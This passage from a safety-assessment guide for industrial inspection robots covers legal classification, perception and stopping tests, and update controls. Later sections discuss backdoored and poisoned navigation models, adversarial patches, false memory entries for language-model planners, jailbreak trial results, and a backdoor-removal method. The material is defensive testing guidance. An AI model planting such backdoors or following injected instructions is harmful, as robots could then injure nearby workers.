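That alone doesn't make the gait network high-risk as part of a machine. The Machinery Regulation must also require an outside assessment, and it uses a narrower definition, under which a safety function serves a protective measure. A gait network moves the robot and doesn't normally protect anyone from it. The likely results for four common models are:

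| Learned part | Could its failure endanger people? | Is it a protective measure? | High-risk as part of a machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person detector that triggers a protective stop | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is "self-evolving" |
| Obstacle avoidance with no separate person detector | Yes | Probably | Probably, on the same condition |
| Gait network | Yes | Usually not | Probably not |
| Gauge reader | Sometimes, through a missed fault | Usually not | Probably not |

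The sandbox team is more cautious about the last two, since it lists locomotion and inspection among the parts that might need certification. Its document predates the Omnibus, so its dates and advice on combining the two laws are outdated. Its reasoning about safety functions is still relevant, because the Omnibus didn't change the Machinery Regulation's definition. No court had ruled on these questions when the team wrote. An assessor should record the manufacturer's classification and reasons without presenting either as settled law.

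The high-risk category determines which legal duties apply, but a model outside it can still cause a serious injury. The site's own risk assessment therefore has to cover the gait network whether or not it is classed as high-risk.

### Duties in the United States and Switzerland

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's Machinery Regulation for industrial robots, so the employer carries more of the legal responsibility. Under the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The federal safety agency, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots, but several of its general rules apply to an inspection round:

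- Exit routes have to stay unobstructed, which is relevant if a robot stops on a narrow staircase.
- Workers who service the robot need protection from unexpected movement, normally by locking out its power.
- Electrical equipment in areas with flammable gas or dust has to be suitable for that area.
- At refineries and other sites with large quantities of hazardous chemicals, employers have to analyse process hazards and review many kinds of change before making them. A robot that takes over safety inspections could well count as such a change.

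It is debatable whether a compromised model is a recognised hazard, but the risk of injury is easier to establish as one because Boston Dynamics already warns of collisions, falls and trapping. An employer who has read those warnings would struggle to claim the hazard was unknown just because an attacker caused the robot's movement. The R15.08 standard isn't law, but a safety inspector could cite it as evidence of what the industry considers practical.

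Switzerland, where ANYbotics is based, has a machinery ordinance modelled on the EU's old Directive. Switzerland and the EU recognise each other's conformity assessments under an agreement. According to the sandbox team, that recognition will end for machinery on 20 January 2027 unless they update the agreement. A Swiss manufacturer would then need a notified body in the EU for any robot that requires outside assessment. A buyer in the EU should check where the body that issued a certificate is based.

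### Two deliveries in March 2027

Suppose an EU refinery receives a new legged robot in March 2027, and an EU electricity company receives a wheeled one for a substation. Both robots navigate using a learned model. The legged robot also relies on its model to avoid people, while the wheeled one has a separate safety-rated scanner for that.

| | Legged robot, refinery | Wheeled robot, substation |
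|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's legal duties | Machinery Regulation and explosion-protection directive | Machinery Regulation |
| Site's legal duties | Worker protection, including a plan of explosive zones | Worker protection, including electrical safety rules |
| Closest voluntary standards | Draft ISO 25785-1 | R15.08, parts of ISO 3691-4 and draft ISO 26058-1 |
| Main gap in those standards | A fall or stop in an explosive area | Contact with live equipment |

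#### The refinery

The robot shares walkways with people, so it needs a way to detect them. Its only detector is learned, and that detector is effectively a safety function. If the manufacturer assessed the robot without a notified body, it must have decided that the detector isn't self-evolving or isn't a safety function. The assessor should ask the manufacturer for its reasons in writing. If the detector isn't a safety function, the robot would have no recognised means of detecting people, and the site would have to keep them apart from it.

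The explosion-protection certificate has to cover every area the robot can reach. If it excludes hydrogen, the site needs a physical barrier between the robot and the hydrogen compressor, not just a virtual boundary. The employer also has to include the robot in its explosion protection document, the written assessment that EU countries require for workplaces with explosive atmospheres.

Adding a separate person detector at the refinery could count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer hadn't planned for it and it created a new hazard or increased a risk, so that the robot needed further protective measures. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the part it affects. It is usually simpler to have the manufacturer fit and certify the detector before delivery.

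The assessor can use the draft ISO 25785-1 as a checklist for falls and loss of balance, if the manufacturer can share a copy. A claim that the robot "complies with ISO 25785-1" would be premature while the standard is a draft.

#### The substation

The scanner simplifies the machinery assessment. It detects people without the learned model, so the robot's manufacturer has a good argument that the model performs no safety function and doesn't need a notified body. The scanner's manufacturer has separate duties if it sells the device independently. That company can assess the scanner without a notified body only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

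The robot carries no loads, so ISO 3691-4 only partly fits. The draft ISO 26058-1 would fit better, but it excludes operation in magnetic fields stronger than the manufacturer specifies. An assessor should compare that specification with measurements taken near the transformers and other high-current equipment. Neither standard replaces the electrical rules on how close a person or a conductive object may come to live parts. A robot with a raised camera mast could come closer than those rules allow without touching anyone.

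It is harder to determine whether the robot is a safety component in the supply of electricity. If it is, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027, and the Omnibus's special treatment of machinery doesn't remove them. The sandbox team offers arguments on both sides. The robot has no fixed connection to the grid and only collects data, which suggests that it isn't a safety component, but a failure could leave a dangerous fault unnoticed. Even if the robot is a safety component, the manufacturer might claim an exemption for systems that only prepare information for a human decision.

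The argument against high-risk status is fairly strong if an engineer checks each reading before acting on it, but weak if the robot's readings automatically switch equipment off or keep it running. The electricity company should therefore find out how its control system uses the readings.

Under a transitional rule, the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply to a robot whose type and model was already on the EU market before the December date, unless its design changes significantly. The Machinery Regulation instead goes by the date each individual robot is placed on the market. A new robot of an existing model can therefore fall under the new machinery rules but not the AI Act's high-risk duties.

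In the United States, the electricity company would not need to make such a classification. It would have to follow OSHA's rules for electric power work, which restrict who may enter energised areas and how close they may come to live parts. It would also have to address collision hazards under the general duty clause, for which R15.08 is the most useful voluntary reference.

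## Testing a robot with learned perception

A robot can comply with every applicable law and still fail to detect a technician kneeling beside a pump. The assessor therefore needs to test for this, starting with recorded images and ending with deliberate attacks on a robot kept away from people. These tests can provide strong evidence that a protective stop works, but much weaker evidence that nobody has tampered with the navigation model, so the assessor should decide beforehand which claim each test is meant to support.

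### What the tests have to show

The main general guidance on AI in safety functions is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to the report, mature safety standards don't deal with AI, and some forbid it. The report sorts AI by its role in a safety function, from level A1 to level D. The examples in the last column apply those levels to an inspection robot.

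| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A learned person detector that triggers a protective stop |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but can't make its decisions | A network that warns staff about a dirty scanner window |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system; B1 if the resulting function can decide automatically, B2 if not | A model that generates test images for the person detector |
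| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A navigation model on a robot with a separate safety scanner |
| D | Sits outside the safety function and can't affect it, because engineers have separated the two | A gauge reader with no connection to the controls |

A navigation model belongs at level C even if a separate scanner protects people, because the model's choice of route affects how often the scanner has to stop the robot. Suppose the stop fails once in 1,000 uses and the robot normally needs it once a day, so that it fails about once every three years. A compromised model that drove the robot at people 100 times a day would increase that to one failure every ten days.

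TR 5469 also divides AI into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods, and for Class III nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. Deep networks usually fall into Class II or III, although the ordinary code that runs them may be Class I. At levels A1 to C, TR 5469's table allows only models that stop learning before use, which rules out a navigation model that keeps learning on site. An assessor can ask the supplier for the level and class of each learned part, and the reasons for assigning them.

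The report discusses adversarial inputs and poisoned training data, but not how to control a malicious attacker. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. BSI, the British standards body, says it includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. It was unfinished in spring 2026, so a supplier can't yet claim to comply with it. Voting on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 1 as a project.

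#### Harm without a fault

Functional safety standards deal mainly with faults, such as a broken wire or a programming error. A learned detector can miss a person in a cloud of steam while every component works as designed. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers this kind of harm. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that a limit in performance or a gap in the specification leads to hazardous behaviour under certain "triggering conditions". Steam is one such condition for a camera that can't see through it.

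Unlike a backdoor's trigger, a triggering condition is not planted by anyone. ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them, and testing is partly meant to find the hazardous ones that nobody knew about. Trials can reveal a problem with steam, since a long enough trial at a refinery will probably include some, but they are poor at finding backdoors because the attacker can choose a trigger that is unlikely to occur during a trial.

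ISO 26262, which covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of AI, are also for road vehicles. Engineers assess ordinary software under ISO 26262 even if it prepares data for an AI model. An assessor of a robot can divide the work the same way, for example by checking the program that smooths Spot's terrain map separately from the learned hazard detector. The failure rates and driving scenarios in vehicle safety cases don't apply to a robot on a steel staircase.

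#### A safety case for the learned parts

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, sets out how to build the part of the argument that concerns a machine-learning component. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) cites it, but the method is for autonomous systems in general. It has six stages, which for a learned person detector might look like this:

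| Stage | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What does the detector have to do, and where? | Site route and hazard analysis |
| Requirements | At what distance must it detect a person, and how reliably? | Stopping distances |
| Data | Do the images cover the site's clothing, postures and weather? | Records of where the data came from |
| Learning | Why did the developers choose this network and training method? | Training records |
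| Verification | Does the model meet its requirements on new data? | Offline tests and simulation |
| Deployment | Does it still do so on the robot, with the robot's other software? | Staged, stopping and site tests |

The method concentrates on safety, so the assessor also has to consider tampering at each stage. A gap is easier to see in the method's argument than in a folder of test reports. If the supplier can't say who recorded the data, for example, good results in the last two stages don't make up for that.

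### Offline perception tests

Offline tests run the model on stored images or laser scans, with no robot moving. They are cheap enough to cover thousands of situations, and a tester can repeat each one exactly. TR 5469 gives four criteria for the test data, which an assessor can turn into questions:

- Does the data include every dangerous situation from the hazard analysis, such as a person lying beside a valve?
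- Does it cover the reasonable variations of each situation, such as night, rain and different work clothes?
- Is there enough data for each situation, and is it diverse enough?
- Does the model give a stable answer when the scene changes in a way that shouldn't matter?

An overall accuracy figure can hide the most dangerous errors. Suppose a test set has 9,900 images of people standing and 100 of people lying down, and the detector misses 50 of the people standing and 60 of those lying down. Its overall accuracy is 98.9%, but it has missed most of the people on the floor. The assessor should ask for the number of people missed in each situation, and for the distance at which the detector first detected the rest.

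The number of images can also be misleading. A camera that records 30 images a second produces 300 images of a person in ten seconds, but they all show the same encounter. If the person's jacket blends into the pipes behind it, the model may miss the person in all 300 for the same reason. A test report should therefore count people and encounters as well as images.

Test images should come from different days and places than the training images, and preferably from a different team. Otherwise a model that has memorised its training scenes can score well. TR 5469 also warns about back-to-back testing, which compares two models to see where they disagree. Two models trained on the same data may have the same gaps. They may also have the same backdoor, so agreement between them is no evidence that the data was clean.

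### Simulation

In simulation, engineers can test scenes that would be too dangerous to stage, such as a person falling down the stairs towards the robot. They can also introduce faults, for instance by freezing one camera or delaying a sensor's data by half a second. TR 5469 recommends running the same scenarios first with the model alone, then with the complete software, and finally with the robot's real computer connected to the simulator. The last step would reveal delays that occur only on the real computer.

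The simulator itself needs testing first. The report names four things to establish:

- whether the simulator suits the purpose;
- whether it can reveal the faults in question;
- whether its calculations are correct;
- whether its results match measurements from the real world.

A simulator for a legged robot might reproduce walls perfectly but treat a wet grating as dry concrete. Its results could then be good evidence about which routes the robot would choose but poor evidence about how often it would fall.

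The assessor can check the simulation against the real robot by asking for the same 20 or 30 scenes to be run on both. If the simulated robot stops in 1.44 metres and the real one needs 1.70, the simulation underestimates the stopping distance by 26 cm, and nobody should use it to justify a clearance smaller than that. The scenes should cover the range of the robot's working conditions, since a simulator can be accurate on level ground and wrong on slopes.

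The supplier should also avoid testing only in the simulator it used for training. In the experiment with false collision shapes, clean and poisoned policies performed almost equally in simulation but differently on the real arm. A second simulator with objects from another source would help, but it wouldn't replace physical tests.

### Staged obstacles and test dummies

Committee F45 of ASTM, an American standards organisation, writes test methods for driverless ground vehicles. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Navigation* (F3244, 2021 edition) requires a vehicle to get through a defined space with little clearance, and calls for statistically significant results. Another F45 document, F3381, describes stationary obstacles so that different testers can use similar ones. ASTM notes that it doesn't specify how a vehicle has to perform, so a supplier can't "pass" it.

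ISO 18646-2 is a test standard for the navigation of service robots. According to ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots — Part 2* (2024), it measures how accurately a robot reaches a position, how far it strays from its path, how it handles narrow passages, how accurately it maps, and whether it detects and avoids obstacles. BSI's *Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* explains that the obstacles vary in shape and material, so the tests could reveal trouble with glass or thin rails. But ISO excludes using the standard to verify or validate safety requirements. A good result is evidence that the robot navigates well, and the assessor still has to test whether it protects people.

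The EU-funded COVR project published protocols that do test safety. The closest one for a patrol robot outdoors is COVR's *Test Mobile Platform to Maintain a Separation Distance* (2021), which COVR wrote for automated agricultural machines. The dummy is a water-filled plastic cylinder 53 cm high and 38 cm wide, with a smaller cylinder on top that brings it to 80 cm. It has a matt olive-green surface. The procedure, slightly shortened, is:

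1. Set up the machine exactly as it will run in use, switch on all its safety functions and let it warm up for an hour.
2. Place the dummy on the machine's path, in the middle of the detection zone and then at each edge.
3. Start far enough away for the machine to reach its planned speed, or up to 110% of it.
4. When the machine has stopped completely, measure the smallest gap between it and the dummy with a laser meter.
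5. Run the test at least ten times for each combination of load, slope, ground, light and weather.

The machine passes if, in every run, the gap stays above a limit set by the risk assessment (0.5 metres in COVR's example). A later passage in the protocol reverses this rule and fails the machine if the largest gap exceeds the limit, which would reject machines for stopping early. The assessor should compare the smallest gap with the limit.

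The extra 10% of speed can change the result. With the earlier assumptions about reaction time and braking, Spot needs 1.44 metres to stop from 1.6 metres a second. If it detects the dummy at 2 metres, it leaves a gap of 0.56 metres and passes. At 1.76 metres a second, it needs 1.65 metres to stop, leaves a gap of 0.35 metres and fails. If the robot's software prevents the higher speed, the assessor needs to know whether anything outside the navigation computer enforces that limit.

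The green cylinder is suitable for testing sensors that react to any solid object, but it is a poor test of a learned person detector, because a model trained on pictures of people may not detect a cylinder as a person. The assessor should add human-shaped dummies dressed in the site's own work clothes and placed standing, kneeling and lying down, with some half hidden behind pipes. Some should move across the robot's path on a rail or cable, since COVR's protocol covers only stationary people.

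### Stopping tests

A stopping test measures what happens after the robot receives a stop signal. COVR's *Maintain safe distance*, written for robot arms, has a formula that also helps with a mobile robot. The person has to be at least this far from the robot's final position when the sensor detects them:

S = C + Z + v·T

C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor reacts, Z is the uncertainty in the person's position, v is the person's speed and T is the time from the signal until the robot stands still. If nobody has measured the person's speed, the protocol uses 1.6 metres a second. In its example, C is 0.2 metres, Z is 0.05 metres and T is 0.49 seconds:

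S = 0.2 + 0.05 + 1.6 × 0.49 = 1.034 m

The arm came to rest 0.81 metres from the reference point, so the sensor had to react at 1.844 metres or further out. It reacted at 1.85 metres, and the arm passed. In the next run the arm took 0.53 seconds to stop, 0.04 seconds longer than before. This raised the required distance to 1.898 metres, and the arm failed. Because such a small difference in time can change the result, the protocol recommends taking at least 1,000 measurements a second.

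COVR excludes arms on mobile platforms from this protocol, but the same sum works for Spot if the robot's stopping distance replaces the arm's position. At top speed, with the values already used, the robot travels 1.44 metres and the person 2.08 metres. Adding C and Z brings the total to 3.77 metres, close to the 4-metre sensing range in Spot's specification sheet.

The protocol also calls for stops at different points in the arm's movement, because nobody can know the worst point beforehand. On a legged robot, the corresponding variable is the point in the stride. A stop with one foot in the air may end differently from a stop with all four on the ground, so the tester should trigger the signal at different points in the stride, on slopes, with the heaviest load, and with both the controlled sit and the power cut. NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2022) lists ASTM tests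 with variable stairs, inclines, gaps and hurdles. Such a test staircase lets the tester repeat a stop many times before anyone tries it at the refinery.

Repeated runs never give exactly the same distance. If conditions stay the same, the chance that the next stop will be longer than all ten before it is 1 in 11, so the longest of ten measurements is not a safe limit. Suppose that ten stops average 1.44 metres with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres. For normally distributed distances, the usual statistical tables give a factor of 3.98 for a limit that covers 99% of stops with 95% confidence:

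1.44 + 3.98 × 0.05 ≈ 1.64 m

The assessor should use 1.64 metres in the safety case. Falls don't follow this distribution, and a single fall in ten runs needs its own investigation.

Some objects will appear too close for the robot to stop. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (F3265) measures how much kinetic energy a vehicle loses before it reaches such an object. If something appeared 1 metre in front of Spot at top speed, the robot would cover 0.8 metres before it began to brake. It would then hit the object at about 1.33 metres a second, with 29 of its original 42 joules. Even after this 31% loss, the calculated force on a leg would be about 1,550 N, or six times the limit for a brief impact.

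One COVR protocol measures force and pressure when a mobile platform traps part of a person's body against a fixed object. Another, *Test Mobile Platform for Dynamic Stability* (2020), uses a tilt sensor to check whether an indoor industrial platform stays stable. A walking robot tilts with every step, so the manufacturer would have to supply a limit that separates a normal step from the start of a fall.

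### Site acceptance

At the site, the assessor repeats some of the earlier tests on the delivered robot, with its final software and the equipment it will carry. These tests should favour conditions that the test hall did not reproduce realistically, such as open gratings, steam, reflective pipe cladding and low sun through a doorway. People should stay off the route until the robot has passed the tests with dummies. Trained staff with a separate stop button can then walk towards the robot while it moves at its lowest speed.

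A virtual boundary needs testing with the robot's position estimate wrong as well as correct. COVR's *Test Mobile Platform for Limit the Range of Motion* (2021) checks whether a mobile robot and its load stay out of a forbidden space, and in particular whether the software uses the right outline for them. Even with the right outline, a robot can cross the boundary if its position estimate is wrong. The assessor can start the robot with a deliberately shifted position estimate and see whether the physical barrier or a separate sensor keeps it out.

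Acceptance tests should also cover what happens after a stop. The tester can block the scanner's field, clear it and record whether the robot starts moving again by itself. They can repeat this check after a lost radio link, an empty battery and a restart of the navigation computer. They should also time how long the people on shift take to move a robot that has lost power.

Each condition needs enough runs to measure its success rate separately. If 290 of 300 acceptance runs take place in clear air and ten in steam, a stop that always works in clear air but fails in half of the steam runs still succeeds in 98.3% of runs overall. TR 5469 suggests including rare but serious events more often than they occur in practice. This matters even more for attacks, because an attacker can wait until steam is present before acting.

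### Attack tests on an isolated robot

The stated purposes of the ASTM, ISO and COVR methods described above do not include testing for deliberate tampering. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* (2021) comes closest, because it also validates the data processing and decisions of an "intelligent control system". But it is for robot arms that work beside people, and it tests whether the system makes good decisions, not whether somebody has tampered with it to cause bad ones. The assessor therefore has to arrange attack tests separately.

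Attack tests should be run in a fenced area with nobody inside, on a robot with no connection to the site's network, the fleet server or the manufacturer's cloud. The testers need written permission from the owner and usually the manufacturer's help. They also need a stop that works without the robot's computer, and a verified copy of the original software to restore afterwards. The robot shouldn't go back to work until someone has confirmed that every component matches that copy.

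The most informative test doesn't involve finding a backdoor. Engineers replace the navigation model with a simple program that sends the worst commands the model could send, such as full speed towards a dummy. If the separate scanner stops the robot every time, the result holds whether the real model would have gone wrong because of a backdoor, a patch or a bug. Other tests cover routes that this one leaves out:

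| What the testers introduce | What a good result looks like |
|---|---|
| Worst-case movement commands in place of the model's | The separate stop keeps the gap above the limit |
| A position error of several metres | The robot detects the disagreement or meets a physical barrier |
| Objects and printed patterns near a ladder, wire or dummy | The detector still finds the hazard at the required distance |
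| A lost or jammed control link | The robot stops as documented, without entering occupied stairs |
| A harmless change to a copy of the model file | A check on separate equipment reports it before the robot walks |
| A command from a device without authorisation | The robot ignores the command and records it |
| A request to mute the scanner or raise the speed limit | The safety controller refuses it |

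Testing one part at a time may miss some failures. Li and colleagues describe how an error in perception can spread into planning and movement, and they identify the fragility of combining data from several sensors as a neglected problem. The testers should therefore repeat some attacks on the complete robot. If it plans with a language model and stores a memory of earlier jobs, they should also plant a false entry in that memory, because a corrupted memory can cause the same unsafe behaviour repeatedly.

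TR 5469 notes that properties that protect a model against adversarial attacks may conflict with those needed for functional safety. For instance, a detector that ignores suspicious patterns might also ignore a person in a boldly striped jacket. After any change that makes the model more resistant to attacks, the tester should rerun the ordinary person-detection tests.

Published attack tests are often small. In the BadNAVer trials, real robots followed 26 of 30 harmful instructions, and with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 95%. Those trials, like the PINA and TurtleBot3 studies, measured whether the attack worked but didn't report how close a robot came to a person, so an assessor who wants that distance will have to measure it.

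### How many runs are enough

Suppose that a stop fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

COVR's ten runs without a failure are therefore weak evidence of reliability. The approximation gives an upper limit of 30% on the failure rate, and the exact formula gives 26%. A stop that fails once in ten runs on average would still pass all ten about 35% of the time. Showing that a stop fails less than once in 100 runs takes about 300 runs without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

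For a failure rate per hour, the same reasoning gives a test time of 3 divided by the rate. Performance level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, so showing that a robot meets this limit by testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. That would take 17 years with twenty robots running day and night, or almost 29 years with Boston Dynamics' test fleet, which runs 2,000 hours a week. If one dangerous failure occurred during testing, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million hours.

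Manufacturers of safety scanners calculate the failure rate from the known failure rates of the components, the structure of the circuit and how well it detects its own faults, rather than testing for 3 million hours. No comparable calculation exists for a neural network that misses people while all its components work. If a learned detector misses one person in 1,000 and the robot meets ten people an hour, it misses someone every 100 hours on average, which is 10,000 times the rate allowed at level d. The two rates measure different kinds of failure, but both kinds put a person in front of the robot in the same danger.

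Comparing success rates is just as slow. In the TurtleBot3 study, the backdoored model reached its goal in 89.1% of runs without a trigger and the clean one in 91.1%. The number of runs needed for each model is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.891 and p₂ = 0.911:

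n = 7.84 × (0.0971 + 0.0811) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,500

At five minutes a run, 3,500 runs of each model would take about 580 hours in total. Even then, the result would show only that the models differ. Retraining a clean model with different random numbers could well change its success rate by two percentage points.

Looking for the backdoor directly depends on the trigger. If it appears in a run with probability q and then works with probability s, the chance of seeing the attacker's movement at least once in n runs is:

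P = 1 − (1 − q·s)ⁿ

If a trigger appears in one of every 1,000 runs and works 83.5% of the time, the success rate of the TurtleBot3 backdoor, testers need about 3,600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work. If the trigger never appears during testing, that chance is zero regardless of the number of runs.

An assessor can raise q by placing likely objects on the route, which is worth a day's work but won't cover every possibility. Testing 200 ordinary site objects one at a time takes 200 runs. If the trigger is a combination of two objects, there are 19,900 pairs, and testing each pair in ten positions and five kinds of lighting takes nearly a million runs. The trigger may also be something that nobody thought to list.

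### What a pass is worth

The protective stop is easier to test than the model because the assessor knows that a person or object in the scanner's field should trigger it. Testers can place one there as often as they like, substituting the worst commands for the model's. If the stop works in all of 300 such runs, its failure rate in those conditions is below 1% with 95% confidence. With the other assumptions of the walkway scenario unchanged, the chance of a collision over 30 encounters would then be at most about 5%, compared with 40% for a stop that failed one time in ten.

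That result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the test conditions resemble those during an attack, so 300 runs with standing dummies are weak evidence that the robot would stop for a person on the floor. The second is that the attacker cannot change the stop function. Stopping runs cannot show this, however many there are; the evidence comes from the wiring, the access controls and the attack tests on the safety controller.

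The assessor can report how the model behaved in the situations tested and which triggers they tried. Even thousands of clean runs would not justify writing "no backdoor" in the safety case.

| Claim | Can testing support it? |
|---|---|
| The separate stop works whatever the model commands | Yes, for the tested speeds, loads, surfaces and postures |
| The robot stays upright or falls away from people when it stops | Partly; each slope and staircase needs its own tests |
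| The learned detector finds people under normal site conditions | Yes, down to a miss rate of about 3 divided by the number of independent encounters |
| The learned detector alone reaches performance level d | Not in any realistic amount of test time |
| The model resists the patches and false signals that the testers tried | Yes, but a new attack may still work |
| The model contains no backdoor | No |

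If a site's protection depends on one of the last three claims, more test runs are unlikely to help much. The money is usually better spent on a separate scanner, a lower speed or a gate, which the assessor can then test.

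## Keeping the assessment valid after updates and incidents

An assessment covers one robot, with particular software, on a particular route. Any of these can change soon after acceptance. For example, the manufacturer may send new weights for the gait network, staff may record a new map, or a maintenance shutdown may fill a quiet walkway with contractors.

One release can affect several parts of an assessment. According to The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 with new Spot Cam* (2026), the January update lets a Spot without an arm go through automatic doors. If an assessor counted such a door as a barrier, that part of the assessment no longer holds. The update also lets staff put up printed markers that make Spot return to its dock or sit down and stay there. An assessor should ask what prevents an intruder from putting up a marker on a narrow staircase.

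Some changes are hard to notice on site. Boston Dynamics can update its cloud-hosted inspection models without updating Orbit, so Orbit's version number stays the same. Staff can also add inspection points from a desk, so the robot may stand in a place that nobody has looked at.

Having more people near the robot can raise the required performance level even if the robot stays the same. In the walkway scenario, the robot passed people for 10 minutes of an eight-hour shift and needed a protective stop at performance level d. If a shutdown crew raises that time to 30 minutes, or 6.25% of the shift, exposure no longer counts as rare and the risk graph requires level e.

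### Which tests to repeat

A simple rule is to repeat every test whose result depended on something that has changed. If the supplier can't say what an update changed, the assessor should repeat all the tests.

| Change | What to repeat before the robot works near people |
|---|---|
| New weights for a hazard or person detector | Offline perception tests and staged dummies |
| New weights for route choice or obstacle avoidance | Clearance from people and obstacles, and narrow passages |
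| New gait weights | Stopping distance, slopes, stairs and loss of power |
| New map or route | Position errors, boundaries, and a check of every staircase, drop, escape route and explosive area within reach |
| New cloud-hosted inspection model | Accuracy of readings; movement tests only if its output can affect the route |
| New ability, such as opening doors | The check of everything within reach, and restarting after a stop |
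| New equipment on the robot | Weight, stopping distance, stability, contact force and sensor blind spots |
| Changed scanner fields, speed limits or stop circuit | All stopping tests, and attack tests on the safety controller |
| More people, or people who don't know the robot | Exposure and the required performance level |

A separate scanner and stop circuit reduce the retesting needed after an update. If the stop worked against worst-case commands, that result remains valid when the route-planning weights change, but not when the gait weights change, because new gait weights can alter how far the robot travels before it stops. A site that relies on ANYmal's learned perception to protect people may have to repeat the perception tests after each quarterly update.

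### When a change is a substantial modification

Under the EU's old Machinery Directive, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, users were unsure whether an upgraded machine needed a new CE mark, the manufacturer's sign that it meets EU law. The Machinery Regulation defines a substantial modification more precisely. It is a physical or digital change, after the machine is on the market or in service, that meets three conditions:

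- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine then needs guards or protective devices that require a change to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Fabrico's *EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a vendor's guide, notes that changes to software, control logic or operating modes can count.

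Recording a new map is normally ordinary use, since the manufacturer expects customers to do it. A gait update that the manufacturer planned for isn't normally a substantial modification. A site that adds a language model to choose routes takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected part if the manufacturer didn't foresee the change and the new risk calls for a scanner wired into the safety controls. Installing a gait network from another company could also be a substantial modification, under the stability condition.

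The legal test covers far fewer changes than the rule for repeating tests. A crowded walkway doesn't modify the machine, but it can still require a better stop function.

### Controls on the model itself

The supplier should sign each weight file, and the robot should load only files with a valid signature. A valid signature, like a matching hash, doesn't rule out a backdoor introduced during training.

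For each release, the supplier should also record which data, simulators and pretrained networks it added. The assessor can then concentrate on the additions. If a contractor's recordings later turn out to be poisoned, the supplier can use these records to find every model trained on them.

In a staged release, a new model goes first to one robot on a route without people, then to a few more, and finally to the whole fleet. Short trials reliably reveal only large problems. Suppose a robot normally falls once in 500 hours and a new gait network doubles that rate. The chance of completing a 100-hour trial without a fall is 82% with the old network and 67% with the new one, so a trial without falls is only weak evidence that the new network is as safe as the old one. Staging still limits how many robots a bad release can reach, although a backdoor may stay dormant through every stage.

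Rollback means restoring the last accepted version, including its map and settings. The site should practise rollback before it is needed. An older version may contain the same backdoor, and an attacker could try to reinstall a signed version with a known flaw. The robot should therefore accept only versions on a current approved list.

The supplier or assessor can also run the old and new models on the same recorded scenes and compare the results scene by scene, because totals can hide new failures. If each model misses a person in 10 of 2,000 scenes, the miss rate is unchanged, but the new model may fail in 10 scenes where the old one worked. Comparing route planning or gait requires a simulator or test course, because each command changes what the robot senses next. The assessor should withhold some scenes from the supplier so that they don't end up in the training data. Like acceptance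 runs, this comparison is unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

#### What ISO/IEC 27001 certification covers

ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for how an organisation manages information security. *ANYbotics gains ISO 27001 for industrial robot security* (Salmon, 2026) reports that ANYbotics passed its certification audit on the first attempt with no non-conformities. The certificate is evidence that the company has an organised system for assessing security risks and controlling access to information, which makes its records of data and software changes more credible.

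ANYbotics says certification can reduce the need for in-depth risk assessments. This may be true of a customer's review of data security, but not of an injury assessment, because the certificate doesn't show that ANYmal stops for a person, stays upright on stairs or has a model without a backdoor. The assessor should ask whether the certificate's scope includes model training, the build system and the signing of updates.

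### What backdoor detection and removal achieve

Most attempts to detect or remove backdoors in robots concern vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, present a method called Bera that repairs the camera image before the robot acts on it. The model divides the image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers, called a visual token. Bera has three steps:

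1. It measures how far each token b is from the tokens in known good runs, using s = (b − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(b − μ). Here μ is the average token and Σ describes the normal variation.
2. Among the tokens with high scores, it selects those that get unusually high weight in the model's deeper layers, where the researchers found that triggers attract attention.
3. It masks the matching patches, and another network fills the gaps using the rest of the picture.

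The researchers tested two models on four tasks, with 30 trials for each result. Bera cut the attack success rate from 90–97% to 3–13%, and success without a trigger fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. One successful attack in 30 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to 17%.

One model was also tested on how often the robot did its proper task despite the trigger, and the average was 74%. The attack still succeeded in about 8% of that model's trials, so in roughly one trial in six the robot apparently did neither its task nor what the attacker wanted. A patrol robot that fails this way could stop on a staircase.

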